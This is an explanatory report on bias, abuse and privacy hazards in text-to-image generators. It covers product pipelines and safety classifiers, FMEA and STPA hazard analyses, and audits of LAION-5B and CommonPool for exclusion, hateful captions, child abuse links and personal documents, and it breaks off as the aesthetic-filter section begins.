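# Social and ethical hazards in text-to-image generation: evidence from training data, model integration and use

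## How a text-to-image product is built and what counts as harm

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called a prompt. The first modern ones appeared in the mid-2010s and made blurry pictures 32 pixels wide. By 2022 the best came close to the quality of photographs, and companies have since built them into chatbots, photo apps and design software. Their documented harms include pictures that stereotype or degrade a group of people, unrequested violent or sexual images, products that work badly for some users, and the abuse of real people with generated pictures. These harms can arise when developers prepare the training data, when a company connects the image generator to other software, or when people use the images. The source of a harm matters because a cleaner dataset doesn't fix a badly written instruction inside a chatbot, and neither a cleaner dataset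 nor a better instruction stops a determined abuser.

Image generation is now an everyday activity. By September 2026 people were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models, in ChatGPT and in other companies' software, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Google's rival Nano Banana models produced 5 billion images within two months of their launch in August 2025, according to Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana has generated 5 billion images in two months*. By May 2026 the total had passed 50 billion, according to a Google figure cited in Neowin's *These 13 Google products now have more than 1 billion users each*. The increase averages about 1.5 billion images a week.

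The two companies traded first place on the Image Arena leaderboard in the first months of 2026, until OpenAI opened a wide lead in April, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. Midjourney is another large competitor, and anyone can download, run and alter open-weight models such as Stable Diffusion. A product's brand does not always show whose generator it uses. Adobe's Firefly software, for example, includes one of OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio*.

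### One prompt on its way through a product

Suppose somebody types "a photo of a doctor" into ChatGPT. The prompt is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out details the image must show, such as the doctor's apparent gender, age, skin colour and clothes, and the room they are in. The system has to fill in these details.

The user's prompt goes first to the language model that answers questions in the chat, which follows the developer's standing instructions, called a system prompt. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, this model determines when to call the image generator and automatically revises the user's prompt. In the guide's example, the revision to a request for a cat hugging an otter adds that both animals should be "cute and friendly". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking" mode that adds reasoning and live web search before the image is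 generated.

The next components are safety classifiers, separate models that block prompts or images judged harmful. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language-model check first refuses requests that break the company's policy, before they reach the image generator. A second model checks all the text and any uploaded pictures that go into the generator, and then the finished image. If the image passes, the user receives it with an invisible watermark and a record of its origin in the file's metadata.

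OpenAI has tested this chain with prompts written to break its rules. With the more precise of the two 2.5 models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a harmless image, the checks blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a forbidden image that would have reached the user. For sexual content, only 10.4% of prompts led to a harmless image, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest. The earlier Images 2.0, in its standard mode, produced 685 forbidden images in the test. The image check caught 598 of them and the prompt check caught 529, with much overlap; together they caught 658 and missed 27. Multiplying any of these rates by 3 billion images a week would be wrong, because ordinary users rarely write such prompts, and OpenAI warns that the numbers do not represent normal traffic.

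These checks are unlikely to catch bias in pictures of doctors. The test covers categories such as sexual content, hate, violence, extremism and self-harm, and the monitor inspects one request and its image at a time. A picture of a white man with a stethoscope breaks no rule, but if a thousand people ask for a doctor and all of them get a white man, there is a problem that can be seen only by comparing the pictures.

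Detecting a lack of diversity in a model's images requires looking at sets of them. *Imagen 3* (Imagen 3 Team, Google, 2024) reports a test that used generic prompts for pictures of people. With Imagen 2, its predecessor, half of the prompts produced only images in a single category of perceived gender. With Imagen 3, about 15% did. These figures depend on a crude classifier that sorts faces into "masculine" and "feminine", but the drop is large.

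### How the generator learns what a doctor looks like

Most of the well-known generators of 2022 to 2024 were diffusion models. Training starts from a very large number of captioned images. Many of the captions are alt text, the description attached to an image on a web page. Software adds random noise to each image, from a little to so much that only noise remains. The model receives the noisy image and the caption and estimates the original. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to bring the estimate closer to the original. It minimises the average of ‖x̂(z, c) − x‖², where x is the original image, z its noisy copy, c the caption and x̂ the model's estimate, with some noise levels counting for more than others.

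To make a new image, the system runs this process in reverse. It starts from pure noise, uses the model's estimate to remove some of it, and repeats the step until a clean picture is left. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end, which saves a lot of computing (Yang, Cheung and Ma, *Text to Image Generation and Editing*, 2025).

The prompt steers each of these steps. A text encoder first turns it into numbers that the generator can use. Some systems take their encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) introduced Google's first Imagen model, which instead used T5, a language model trained only on text. Human raters preferred the results.

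A second device, guidance, makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. At each step the model makes one estimate of the noise with the prompt and one without it, and the system combines them:

estimate used = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt)

With w = 1 the guidance is off. With w = 3 the system takes three times the estimate made with the prompt and subtracts twice the estimate made without it, which pushes the image further towards the prompt. The same network can make both estimates because the developers blanked out the caption for about 10% of its training examples. Raising w makes the image match the prompt more closely, but too high a value makes the colours garish and the image unnatural.

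This procedure links the word "doctor" to certain pictures through regularities alone, without any definition of a doctor. If most of the photographs with "doctor" in the caption show men, the model will mostly turn noise into pictures of men. Men could appear even more often in the output than in the data. Saharia and colleagues warn that generative models may drop the less common kinds of example from their output altogether, which would compound any bias in the dataset.

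Recent systems depart from this design. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes image generation as built into the language model itself. OpenAI's image models since then have been autoregressive, which means that they generate an image as a sequence of small pieces, predicting each from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Google's Nano Banana 2 also builds on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Model Card*. Findings about CLIP or guidance may therefore not apply to the systems that most people use in late 2026, though the training data and the software around the generator still matter.

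### Three stages at which harm can enter

In May 2022 Saharia and colleagues were already worried about the data used to train text-to-image models. They had trained Imagen on about 460 million image and text pairs from inside Google and about 400 million from LAION, a public dataset scraped from the web. An audit of LAION had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. In their own small-scale tests, Imagen showed a general bias towards lighter skin and tended to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting professions. They released neither the code nor a public demo, and cautioned against any user-facing tool built "without close care and attention to the contents of the training dataset". Even so, Stable Diffusion was open to the public by August, and Google itself now offers image generators to very large numbers of people.

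The warning concerned mainly what this report's terms place in the data stage, the preparation of the training set.

That stage covers collecting, captioning and filtering images, so it determines which photographs carry the word "doctor". If web pages label a man "doctor" and a woman "female doctor", images generated from the word "doctor" alone will lean male. *Imagen 3* describes removing violent, unsafe, low-quality and AI-generated images, giving near-duplicates less weight, and adding captions written by Google's Gemini models. Each of these steps is sensible, but each can change who appears as a doctor.

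At the integration stage, developers join the generator to other components in a product. A language model may add a gender or an ethnicity that the user never mentioned. A classifier may block a harmless request or let a harmful one pass. The text encoder belongs partly to the data stage and partly to the integration stage. Saharia and colleagues concede that Imagen inherits the social biases of the language model it uses as its encoder. Those biases came from training data that the generator's developers did not collect, and entered the product when the developers chose that component.

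A prompt and an image can each be harmless but cause harm together. *Imagen 3* gives the example of the prompt "image of a pig" paired with a picture of a person from a marginalised group. The pairing is an insult, and a check that looks at only the prompt or only the image will miss it.

The use stage covers what people do with the product. A hospital may put the generated doctor on its recruitment page. A fraudster may have him recommend a fake cure, and someone else may upload a photograph of their own doctor and ask for a nude. The safeguards differ here too, since a person who runs an open-weight model at home can leave out the classifiers.

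### Hazard, harm and intent

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm, which is the resulting bad effect on somebody. A generator that nearly always draws doctors as men is a hazard even when nobody is using it. Harm occurs when, for instance, a school uses its pictures in a careers leaflet and the girls who read it see no one like themselves. Most technical tests measure hazards, because researchers can count images far more easily than they can measure consequences.

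Two kinds of harm recur in the research, and the same skew in a generator can cause both. Representational harm comes from depicting a group in a way that demeans, stereotypes or erases it. It can reach people who have never used the product, and the hazard may become a harm as soon as somebody sees the picture. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a product works worse for some groups than for others. A minor case is a surgeon who wants a picture for her clinic's website and has to rewrite the prompt four times before the doctor looks anything like her.

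*Imagen 3* divides the risks of content by intent, into deliberate misuse, such as disinformation, fraud and hateful material, and failure under innocent use. The second group includes stereotypes, the sexualised depiction of women and girls, and harmful images in response to harmless prompts. These groups match the stages of training data, model integration and use only loosely, because what an abuser can get out of a model depends partly on what its developers left in the training data and which checks they built around it. A prompt also does not reliably reveal intent. Someone who requests an image of a doctor holding a bottle of pills could use it in a pharmacy's advertisement or a scam.

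### What different kinds of evidence can reach

For the data stage, audits of training sets show what a dataset contains, and studies that compare datasets with generated images test how much of that content appears in the output. Audits of generated images measure skew directly, but an audit of a finished product cannot separate the effects of data and integration. Experiments can separate them by changing one component and holding the others fixed. Incident reports cover real products and real users, but often without enough access to the system's internals to determine where the fault lay. A safety-engineering study has also examined all three stages to predict possible hazards rather than count observed ones.

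Interviews, experiments on viewers and counts of deliberate abuse mostly cover the use stage. They come closest to measuring harm itself, including how people feel when they see their own group in the pictures, what viewers come to believe, and how many people are shown in sexual images without their consent.

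## Hazard analysis: predicting what can go wrong at each stage

Engineers who design aircraft or medical devices use hazard analysis to try to find out how a design could hurt people before anyone uses it. They break the design into parts, list what could go wrong and revise the design. The method doesn't require a finished product or access to the inside of an AI model, so a single study can cover training data, integration and use. Its weakness is that the hazards it lists may never have occurred.

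In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied two established hazard analysis methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to text-to-image products for artists at each of the three stages. To learn how people build and use such products, they held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries and interviewed 8 people who had developed, evaluated or released text-to-image models. They did not test a model. The lead researcher did all six analyses, at 10 to 12 hours each, and three colleagues commented on drafts. The analyses themselves took one person less than two working weeks, which is little time compared with auditing billions of training images.

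### Failure mode and effects analysis

FMEA dates from the 1940s, when engineers used it on military technology. The analyst first splits a system or process into steps, each with a function. For the data stage, Rismani and colleagues took the steps from public documentation of Parti, a Google image generator. The six steps are all filters, which remove sensitive data, non-English text, sexual images, text associated with sexual content, captions that match their image poorly, and captions made up mostly of numbers.

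The analyst then lists failure modes, the ways in which each step can go wrong. A filter can fail to work at all, work only partly, remove too much, or do something nobody intended. For each failure mode the analyst writes down the effect, the cause and the check that might catch it, and gives each of these a score from 1 to 10. The effect gets a score for severity and the cause a score for likelihood. The check gets a score for difficulty of detection, where 10 means that the failure would probably go unnoticed. Multiplying the scores gives the risk priority number:

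risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000, and the team deals with the highest numbers first. The scores in this example are invented:

| Failure of a filter for sexual images | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It misses intimate photographs that somebody posted without the subject's consent | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
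| It throws out ordinary photographs of women in summer clothes | 5 | 7 | 4 | 140 |
| It mistakes some sand dunes for bare skin and throws them out | 2 | 10 | 7 | 140 |

A team that set priorities by this number alone would have no reason to deal with the intimate photographs before the sand dunes. Ties like this are common, since the 1,000 possible combinations of scores yield only 120 different products. The ranking is also sensitive to small differences in scoring. If a second analyst gives the missed photographs a 3 for likelihood instead of a 2, their number rises from 140 to 210.

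One problem is that the scores are ranks, but multiplying them treats them as quantities. A failure scored 4 for likelihood need not happen twice as often as one scored 2. In radiotherapy, where hospitals use the same formula, the *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026) describes the scales for likelihood and detection as "highly non-linear" but keeps the multiplication for consistency and convenience.

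Rismani and colleagues' sample scores show the same problem. If developers forget to filter out sensitive data, the severity is 10 but the risk priority number is only 80. If the filter works but removes too much harmless data, the number is 112. This makes some sense, because a routine check before training would easily reveal a missing filter, while a half-working filter, which is harder to notice, scores 315. But the low score is right only if somebody does the check. At the integration stage, a prompt filter that nobody has updated and one that misses Arabic written in Latin letters both score 294, although the first leaves a gap for everybody and the second for particular languages.

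### System-theoretic process analysis

STPA, which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed with John Thomas, is based on her view that most accidents in complex, software-dependent systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, and only some with a broken part (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). For example, a safety classifier can work exactly as configured and still let harmful content through because somebody chose its settings for another product.

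The analyst first identifies losses, the things that people with a stake in the system value and could lose. Rismani and colleagues identified six from their interviews and workshops: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analyst then identifies the hazards that could lead to those losses. At the integration stage, these hazards were an image that does not match the prompt, no image at all, and an unsafe image.

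The third step is to draw a diagram of who controls what, called the control structure. A controller, which may be a person, a team or software, acts on something below it and receives feedback about the result. The integration diagram has two teams at the top. The responsible machine-learning team sets the rules for acceptable content, and the other team builds the product. Below them are the prompt filter, the image generator and the filter for finished images.

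The analyst then goes through the control actions, the commands that pass down the diagram, and asks when each would be unsafe. There are four possibilities: the controller fails to act, acts when it should not or in the wrong way, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon or goes on too long. Finally, the analyst works out why a controller might do any of these and describes the causes in loss scenarios. STPA produces a list of unsafe control actions and of requirements that would prevent them, but no score.

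One control action is setting the threshold of the filter for finished images. If the responsible machine-learning team leaves an old threshold in place, unsafe images may pass. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) returned to the same case in *From Silos to Systems* and asked why a team would do that. The team may have too little time, responsibility for the setting may be unclear, or nobody may know how to change a component already embedded in the product. A better classifier would not fix any of these problems, and each calls for a different remedy.

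### What the two methods turned up

| Stage | What FMEA divided up | Failure modes | What STPA examined | Unsafe control actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 6 filtering steps | 22 | 4 control actions | 22 |
| Integration | 3 models | 14 | 6 control actions | 16 |
| Use | 3 steps of an artist's workflow | 11 | 3 control actions | 9 |

The 22 failure modes in the data stage consist of six filters that do not work, six that work only partly, six that remove too much, and four cases of unintended behaviour. This total depends largely on the number of steps and the standard questions asked about each. The use stage has a lower count partly because the analysis covered only three of the seven steps in the artist's workflow. The counts therefore do not show that the data stage is twice as dangerous as the use stage. The 22 unsafe control actions are harder to inspect because the published appendix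 repeats the integration list where the data list should be.

The researchers judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes in the data had clear social or ethical implications, while the other ten concerned image quality or the match between text and image. The most original of the 12 involves the filter for non-English text. It may not recognise an English word that a community has only recently coined, so it discards the caption and the picture with it. The generator is then never trained on the word, and an artist from that community who types it gets something else. New words often come from historically marginalised groups, so the product would work badly for artists from those groups. This quality-of-service harm starts in the data and becomes visible only in use, and most people would consider the filter that causes it harmless.

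Using STPA, Rismani and colleagues also found the filter problem, along with failures in how people work together. In one, the responsible machine-learning team tells the product team too late what to filter out of the training data. They linked this delay to all three of their hazards for the data stage, namely poor image-text pairs, harmful content and a lack of diversity. Follow-up work by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggests that the delay might happen because the responsible machine-learning team has too many reviews waiting, or because the product team has not explained what the product is for. Processing then goes ahead with default filters. An outside auditor who found harmful images in that dataset would correctly report a data problem, but the cause would be the late instructions.

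A third finding is that the integration diagram shows no feedback from the output filter to the product team. That team adjusts the image generator, while the responsible machine-learning team designs the classifiers around it. The generator could keep producing forbidden images, with the filter catching most of them, and the people able to retrain it would not know. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.5, the checks had to stop most of the attempts at sexual content, which shows how much can depend on that last layer.

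For the use stage, the researchers imagined a filmmaker making a storyboard for a client. The client's brief may arrive late or be too restrictive. The product may reject the filmmaker's native language or block a legitimate prompt, and the filmmaker may give up after a few bad results. Most of these are ordinary tool failures, but they become social harms if they mainly affect some groups. The analysis also includes an artist who selects an image that could hurt a particular audience. Rismani and colleagues note that this is not always a failure, since some art is meant to provoke. Analysts therefore need to establish the image's purpose before they can use the method to judge such a case.

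### Maps of risk drawn from the literature

Researchers can also anticipate harm by collecting what others have predicted or found. Bird, Ungless and Kasirzadeh (2023), in *Typology of Risks of Generative Text-to-Image Models*, started with eight papers, used them to find more, and identified 22 types of risk. Nine fall under discrimination and exclusion, six under harmful misuse, and seven under misinformation and disinformation. The total matches the two counts of 22 for the data stage only by coincidence.

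For each risk, Bird and colleagues identify which of six groups are exposed to it: developers, data sources, data subjects, users, people affected by the output, and regulators. Separating data sources from data subjects is helpful because their complaints can differ. A photographer may want payment or credit, while the woman in the photograph may never have agreed to the picture being online.

Bird and colleagues also separate risks that researchers had only anticipated from those they had studied empirically. In mid-2023, 15 of the 22 risks had at least one empirical study. Researchers had anticipated fraud, violent or taboo content, and miscommunication between cultures, but had not studied them. They had neither anticipated nor studied the other four: religious bias and ageism, bias against dialects, harm to the workers who moderate images before release, and threats to cybersecurity.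 Dialect bias is close to the problem of the language filter, so two groups of researchers reached similar concerns by different routes in the same year. This makes the concern more credible, though neither group had measured it.

*Situating the social issues of image generation models* (Katirai, Garcia and colleagues, 2023) sorts the literature into seven clusters of issues (data, intellectual property, bias, privacy, and effects on the informational, cultural and natural environments) and places them in four phases: data acquisition, model design, deployment, and the use of generated images. Bias, for instance, enters with scraped data, persists through training, can grow when human annotators help refine the model, and can enter again when a company secretly alters a user's prompt. Published images may then end up in the next training set. The review also cites OpenAI's finding that removing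 sexual content from training data unintentionally led to fewer women in images from neutral prompts.

Katirai and colleagues conclude that each cluster matters throughout the life cycle, and they offer an empty grid of phases and issues for others to fill in. Their conclusion is probably accurate, but it gives a developer little help in choosing what to fix first. They also cover integration in less detail than the hazard analysis does. Their deployment phase consists of input, platform and output, with no separate category for the classifiers around the generator.

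A third list, *Generative AI Models* (2024), covers text, image and video generators together and has 28 risks: nine from proper use, seven from misuse and twelve from attacks. The three lists have different totals (22, seven and 28) mostly because some divide the subject more finely than others.

These reviews include harms that the storyboard analysis left out, such as lost work for illustrators, copyright infringement and the energy used in training. But they cover only published information, and companies rarely publish internal failures such as a filter specification reaching the data team two weeks late. A diagram of the organisation is more useful for finding failures of that kind.

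### Later work

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon continued with STPA alone and adapted it for AI systems generally. Besides the text-to-image case, they analysed a warning system for sepsis in premature babies and a system that sets insulin doses. One of their additions accounts for how retraining, an update or a wider range of uses can make an earlier version's safeguards inadequate. Another allows a component to be controlled in one relationship and act as a controller in another.

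Both additions matter for current image products. The 2023 diagram has no language model between the user and the generator, whereas ChatGPT has one that revises prompts. The user controls this model with a request, and the model controls the generator with the revised prompt. Adding the language model to the diagram makes new unsafe control actions easy to find. For example, it may add a gender nobody asked for or pass on an underspecified prompt unchanged.

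In 2025 and 2026, researchers applied these methods well beyond image generation. They have recently applied STPA to the most advanced general-purpose models, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA from models and data to the people and rules around them, where failures include unclear lines for reporting a problem. *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes* (2026) treats unfairness as something like a hazard and looks for it in organisations' procedures.

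The labour involved has also tempted engineers to hand the analysis to AI. According to *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), language models speed up writing an FMEA and can suggest failures that nobody had listed, but their scores for severity, likelihood and detection are inconsistent and need human checking. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a language-model tool that itself performs hazard analysis. One hazard it found was that a report could be emailed with errors still unresolved.

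Other researchers work backwards from incidents. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) uses the concept of a failure mode from FMEA to explain real incidents, and *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) does something similar with 1,331 incidents involving children. Unlike analysis of a diagram, such collections can show that a predicted failure has happened.

### How much the predictions can bear

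A hazard analysis lists what could go wrong. It doesn't measure how often a language filter discards new words or how many artists notice. Even the likelihood score in FMEA is an analyst's estimate on a ten-point scale, so it would be wrong to quote it as a frequency.

The result also depends heavily on who draws the diagram. In the work of Rismani and colleagues, the data stage begins after somebody has chosen the source datasets, so it doesn't cover whether the people in the photographs consented. The six losses came from artists, engineers and specialists in responsible AI, and they don't include privacy or dignity. The use stage has a client, a filmmaker and a viewer, but nobody who wants to make nude images of a classmate. The researchers mention non-consensual sexual images as a possible result of poor filtering, but someone who had been the target of such images would surely have put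 that loss near the top and drawn a different diagram.

There is another reason to be cautious about the claim that FMEA and STPA can uncover social and ethical risks, which engineers did not design them to find. Several of the researchers had already written a taxonomy of social harms from algorithms, and they presented it to the artists in the workshops. People with that background might have thought of many of the same problems without either method. The study had no comparison group that worked without FMEA or STPA, so it does not show how much the methods contributed. The best evidence for them is the finding about late filter requirements, which follows directly from asking whether each instruction could come too late.

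Rismani and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They call the analyses proof-of-concept illustrations and warn that false assumptions in the diagram make the results incomplete or inaccurate. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. They say they compared their findings with the existing literature, and that fuller validation is hard because the method tries to predict failures that have not yet occurred. They want teams to keep revising such analyses and other researchers to criticise them until good practice emerges.

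Comparison with the literature can check the familiar findings but not the new ones, which the literature lacks. The later paper by Rismani, Dobbe and Moon proposes a more practical check, in which several analysts with deliberately different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. This would show how far the results depend on the analyst, but not how often each hazard occurs. Even if five analysts agree that a filter deletes a community's vocabulary, someone still has to examine the dataset and count how often it happens.

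## Audits of training datasets and of the filters that shape them

Researchers have mostly audited LAION-5B and similar training datasets, because these are public. LAION is a small German non-profit, and Stability AI trained the early versions of Stable Diffusion on its data.

### How LAION built its dataset

LAION-5B is a table of 5.85 billion links to images on the web, each with a caption and a few scores. Anyone who wants to train a model on it must first download the images from the sites that host them. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they assembled the dataset.

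They began with Common Crawl, an organisation that has archived public web pages since 2008. They collected links to images with alt text from these pages and used software to detect the language of the text. They then downloaded the images and discarded any image-text pair whose text had fewer than five characters or whose image file was under 5 kilobytes.

The step that removed most of the data used CLIP. The model turns an image into a list of numbers, u, and its caption into another list, v. Their cosine similarity measures how well the two match:

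similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common. LAION kept an English pair if it scored at least 0.28. For other languages it used a multilingual version of CLIP and a threshold of 0.26. Filtering reduced about 50 billion pairs to just under 6 billion. Of these, 2.32 billion have English captions and 2.26 billion have captions in more than 100 other languages. The remaining 1.27 billion have no clear language, often because the caption only names a product or a place.

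A pornographic image with an accurate caption passes this test easily. LAION therefore ran another classifier, which scored each image for sexual content and marked about 3% as unsafe. It tagged these images but kept them in the table, so that whoever trained a model could decide what to do with them. Schuhmann and colleagues recommended the dataset for academic research only, and advised against using it in products without first carefully studying the resulting models' biases.

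### Whom the caption filter drops

A filter that discards nine pairs in ten need not change who appears in a dataset if it treats everyone's pictures alike. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, tested this on CommonPool, a later dataset of 12.8 billion pairs that other researchers built from Common Crawl in much the same way. Its makers published it before CLIP filtering, so anyone can apply the filter and see what it removes.

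The auditors took a random sample of 12.8 million pairs and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as CommonPool's makers had done. They then compared how often each kind of pair passed this filter. Pairs with English captions passed 48% of the time. Since only 30% of all pairs passed, this raises the English share of the dataset from 35.5% to about 57%. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI trained this version of CLIP on English captions, and it may not hold for LAION-5B, where a multilingual CLIP scored the other languages. Images from websites in non-Western countries also passed less often. That gap shrank but did not always disappear among pairs with English captions.

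Captions containing words such as "gay", "lesbian" or "transgender" passed filtering less often than captions with other identity words. The auditors also ran Amazon's face-recognition software on 100,000 of the pictures and found about 11,000 that showed exactly one face. There were 42% more faces labelled male than female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men, but older women passed less often than older men.

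Hong and colleagues use the term "exclusion amplification" for cases in which an already scarce group loses a larger share of its images. Their results for gender and language fit this description, but their results for race fit it poorly. About two-thirds of the faces fell into the white group, but these images passed the filter less often than those in the Black and Latino groups. Images in the Asian group passed least often.

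None of this proves that CLIP scores a pair lower because of the person in the picture. Hong and colleagues accept that one group's images may come from websites with better alt text. The labels are also rough, because Amazon's software recognises only two genders, and "black" and "white" described clothes so often that the auditors left those words out. A developer can use the pass rates alone to find out who is missing, but would need to know the cause to repair the filter.

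Stock-photo sites had by far the highest pass rate of any kind of website. A picture agency's posed photo of a doctor is therefore probably more likely to reach the training set than a snapshot from a village clinic.

### Hateful captions

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested whether hateful captions are more common in a larger dataset. They drew 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M, which LAION released in 2021, and 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B. A language classifier gave each caption a probability of being hateful. The share scoring above 0.5 was 0.298% in the smaller dataset and 0.344% in the larger, a rise of 15%. They report a more cautious 12%, which compares the top of the first figure's margin of error with the bottom of the second's. Across the whole datasets, these rates correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 8 million captions.

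Birhane and colleagues conclude that scale makes hateful content worse, but two datasets are not enough to show that, particularly when LAION filtered them differently. According to *LAION-400M* (2021), LAION chose a CLIP threshold of 0.3 for the smaller dataset by looking at examples. It later lowered the threshold to 0.28 for the larger one. Birhane and colleagues mention two possible explanations for their result: the lower threshold, and the larger dataset drawing on worse parts of the web. The comparison does show that an auditor who measures a small release cannot assume that the next one will be equally clean.

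The rates also depend on what the classifier classifies as hate. It gave a score of 0.90 to a headline claiming that Joe Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants, though readers would disagree about whether that headline is hostile or ordinary politics.

LAION's tag for sexual images misses many hateful captions because the classifier that assigns it analyzes only the image. About 6% of the flagged images had hateful captions, compared with 0.24% of the unflagged ones. But unflagged images make up about 97% of the dataset, so deleting every flagged image would still leave more than half of the hateful captions. Among those remaining captions, the auditors found descriptions of sexual violence against women paired with inoffensive pictures. A generator trained on such pairs could learn to associate ordinary images with abusive words, although the audit did not test whether any model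 had.

### Child sexual abuse material

People who worked with LAION-5B had long suspected that it contained links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, LAION's leaders discussed the possibility in public chats as early as 2021. Nobody had counted the links, partly because the law forbids searching for such images.

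David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory used several kinds of automatic matching to count child sexual abuse images without viewing them, as reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). He explained the procedure in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). The team took links that LAION's own classifier had rated as probably unsafe and sent them to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such material, checked the matches. The team then used other software to find likely abuse images that nobody had catalogued, and sent these to the Canadian centre too.

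The researchers checked more than 32 million entries and found 3,226 suspected instances of CSAM, of which outside organisations confirmed 1,008, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). About 30% of the links they checked were dead, so they could not examine those images, although earlier users of the dataset may have downloaded them. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what they found.

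LAION had tried to keep such images out with keywords and a classifier. Thiel said that LAION could have removed every known image by working with a child protection organisation, because these organisations keep lists of image fingerprints. In its first statement in response, LAION stressed that it had applied rigorous filters and that its datasets contain only links. The datasets do contain only links, but developers download the linked images to train a model.

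LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. LAION (2024) reports comparing the entries with about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a list from Stanford, and removing the 2,236 matches. Thiel had pointed out that if only those links were removed, anyone could compare the old table with the new one and obtain a list of addresses for abuse images. LAION also deleted tens of millions of other entries, most of them probably adult material, so the illegal links are hidden among them. The stricter of the two new versions lacks 176 million of the original entries.

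LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes claims of many thousands, but the bound holds only for images that its partners already knew about. LAION also matched exact fingerprints, which change if somebody resizes or crops a picture. Thiel's higher estimate allows for dead links and uncatalogued images, but it is a guess. The number in the original dataset is therefore unknown. Both sides agree that classifiers alone are not enough and that dataset builders should use the fingerprint lists.

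The effect of these images on the models is less clear. The Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, cautions that their presence "does not necessarily indicate" a drastic influence on output. A model that has learned about children and about adult sexual activity may be able to combine the two without having trained on any abuse images. If so, removing 2,236 links would not prevent this, and it does not change models that developers have already trained. The report adds that the images probably still have some influence, and that repeated copies could reinforce the likeness of particular victims. Every full download of the dataset also made another copy of the pictures, which harms those victims even if no generator is involved.

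### Passports, résumés and faces

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examine whether the people in a dataset had consented to being there, a question the hazard analysis did not cover. They downloaded the 12.8 million-pair sample of CommonPool in April 2025 and searched the captions, the images and the text inside the images. They found credit cards with their security codes, passports, driving licences, US social security numbers and children's birth certificates.

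Counting the résumés in CommonPool required careful checking. The auditors searched a sample of one thousandth of the dataset by keyword, which led to 3,634 images. They removed those that were illegible, fictional or not résumés, leaving 805. They then looked for each person online and counted only the 168 résumés that shared at least three details with the person's public profile or press coverage. The whole dataset should therefore contain about 168,000, and the auditors give a range of 136,000 to 200,000. The true number of real people's résumés is higher, because many applicants have no public profile. Some of the résumés disclosed a disability, the result of a background check, or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

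To protect people, CommonPool's download program blurs every face that a detector has found, unless the user switches the blurring off. Hong and colleagues ran a second detector on 100,000 images and checked by hand those in which the first had found no face. They identified 854 images with real human faces, which implies between 100 million and 119 million such images in the full dataset. Most of these faces cover less than 400 square pixels (a square of 20 by 20), so the number of people recognisable from them would be far below 100 million.

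Someone who posted a résumé in 2015 to find a job could hardly have agreed to its use in training an image model. The EU's data protection law covers personal data even when it is public. The privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt much "publicly available" information, and Hong and colleagues argue that this exemption is too broad. Opting out is difficult because people must first discover that they are in the dataset. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION developer told them that the hosting website was responsible.

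CommonPool's makers intended it for research, and it is unclear whether any commercial image generator has trained on it. CommonPool overlaps substantially with LAION-5B, which draws on the same web archive. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen have all used LAION's data, so they may have trained on some of the same documents, but the audit did not check this.

### The aesthetic filter

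LAION also published selections of images that scored highly on its LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that estimates how people would rate an image's attractiveness from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on such a selection. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, 2026) examined which kinds of images the predictor scores highly and then tried to find out where this pattern came from.

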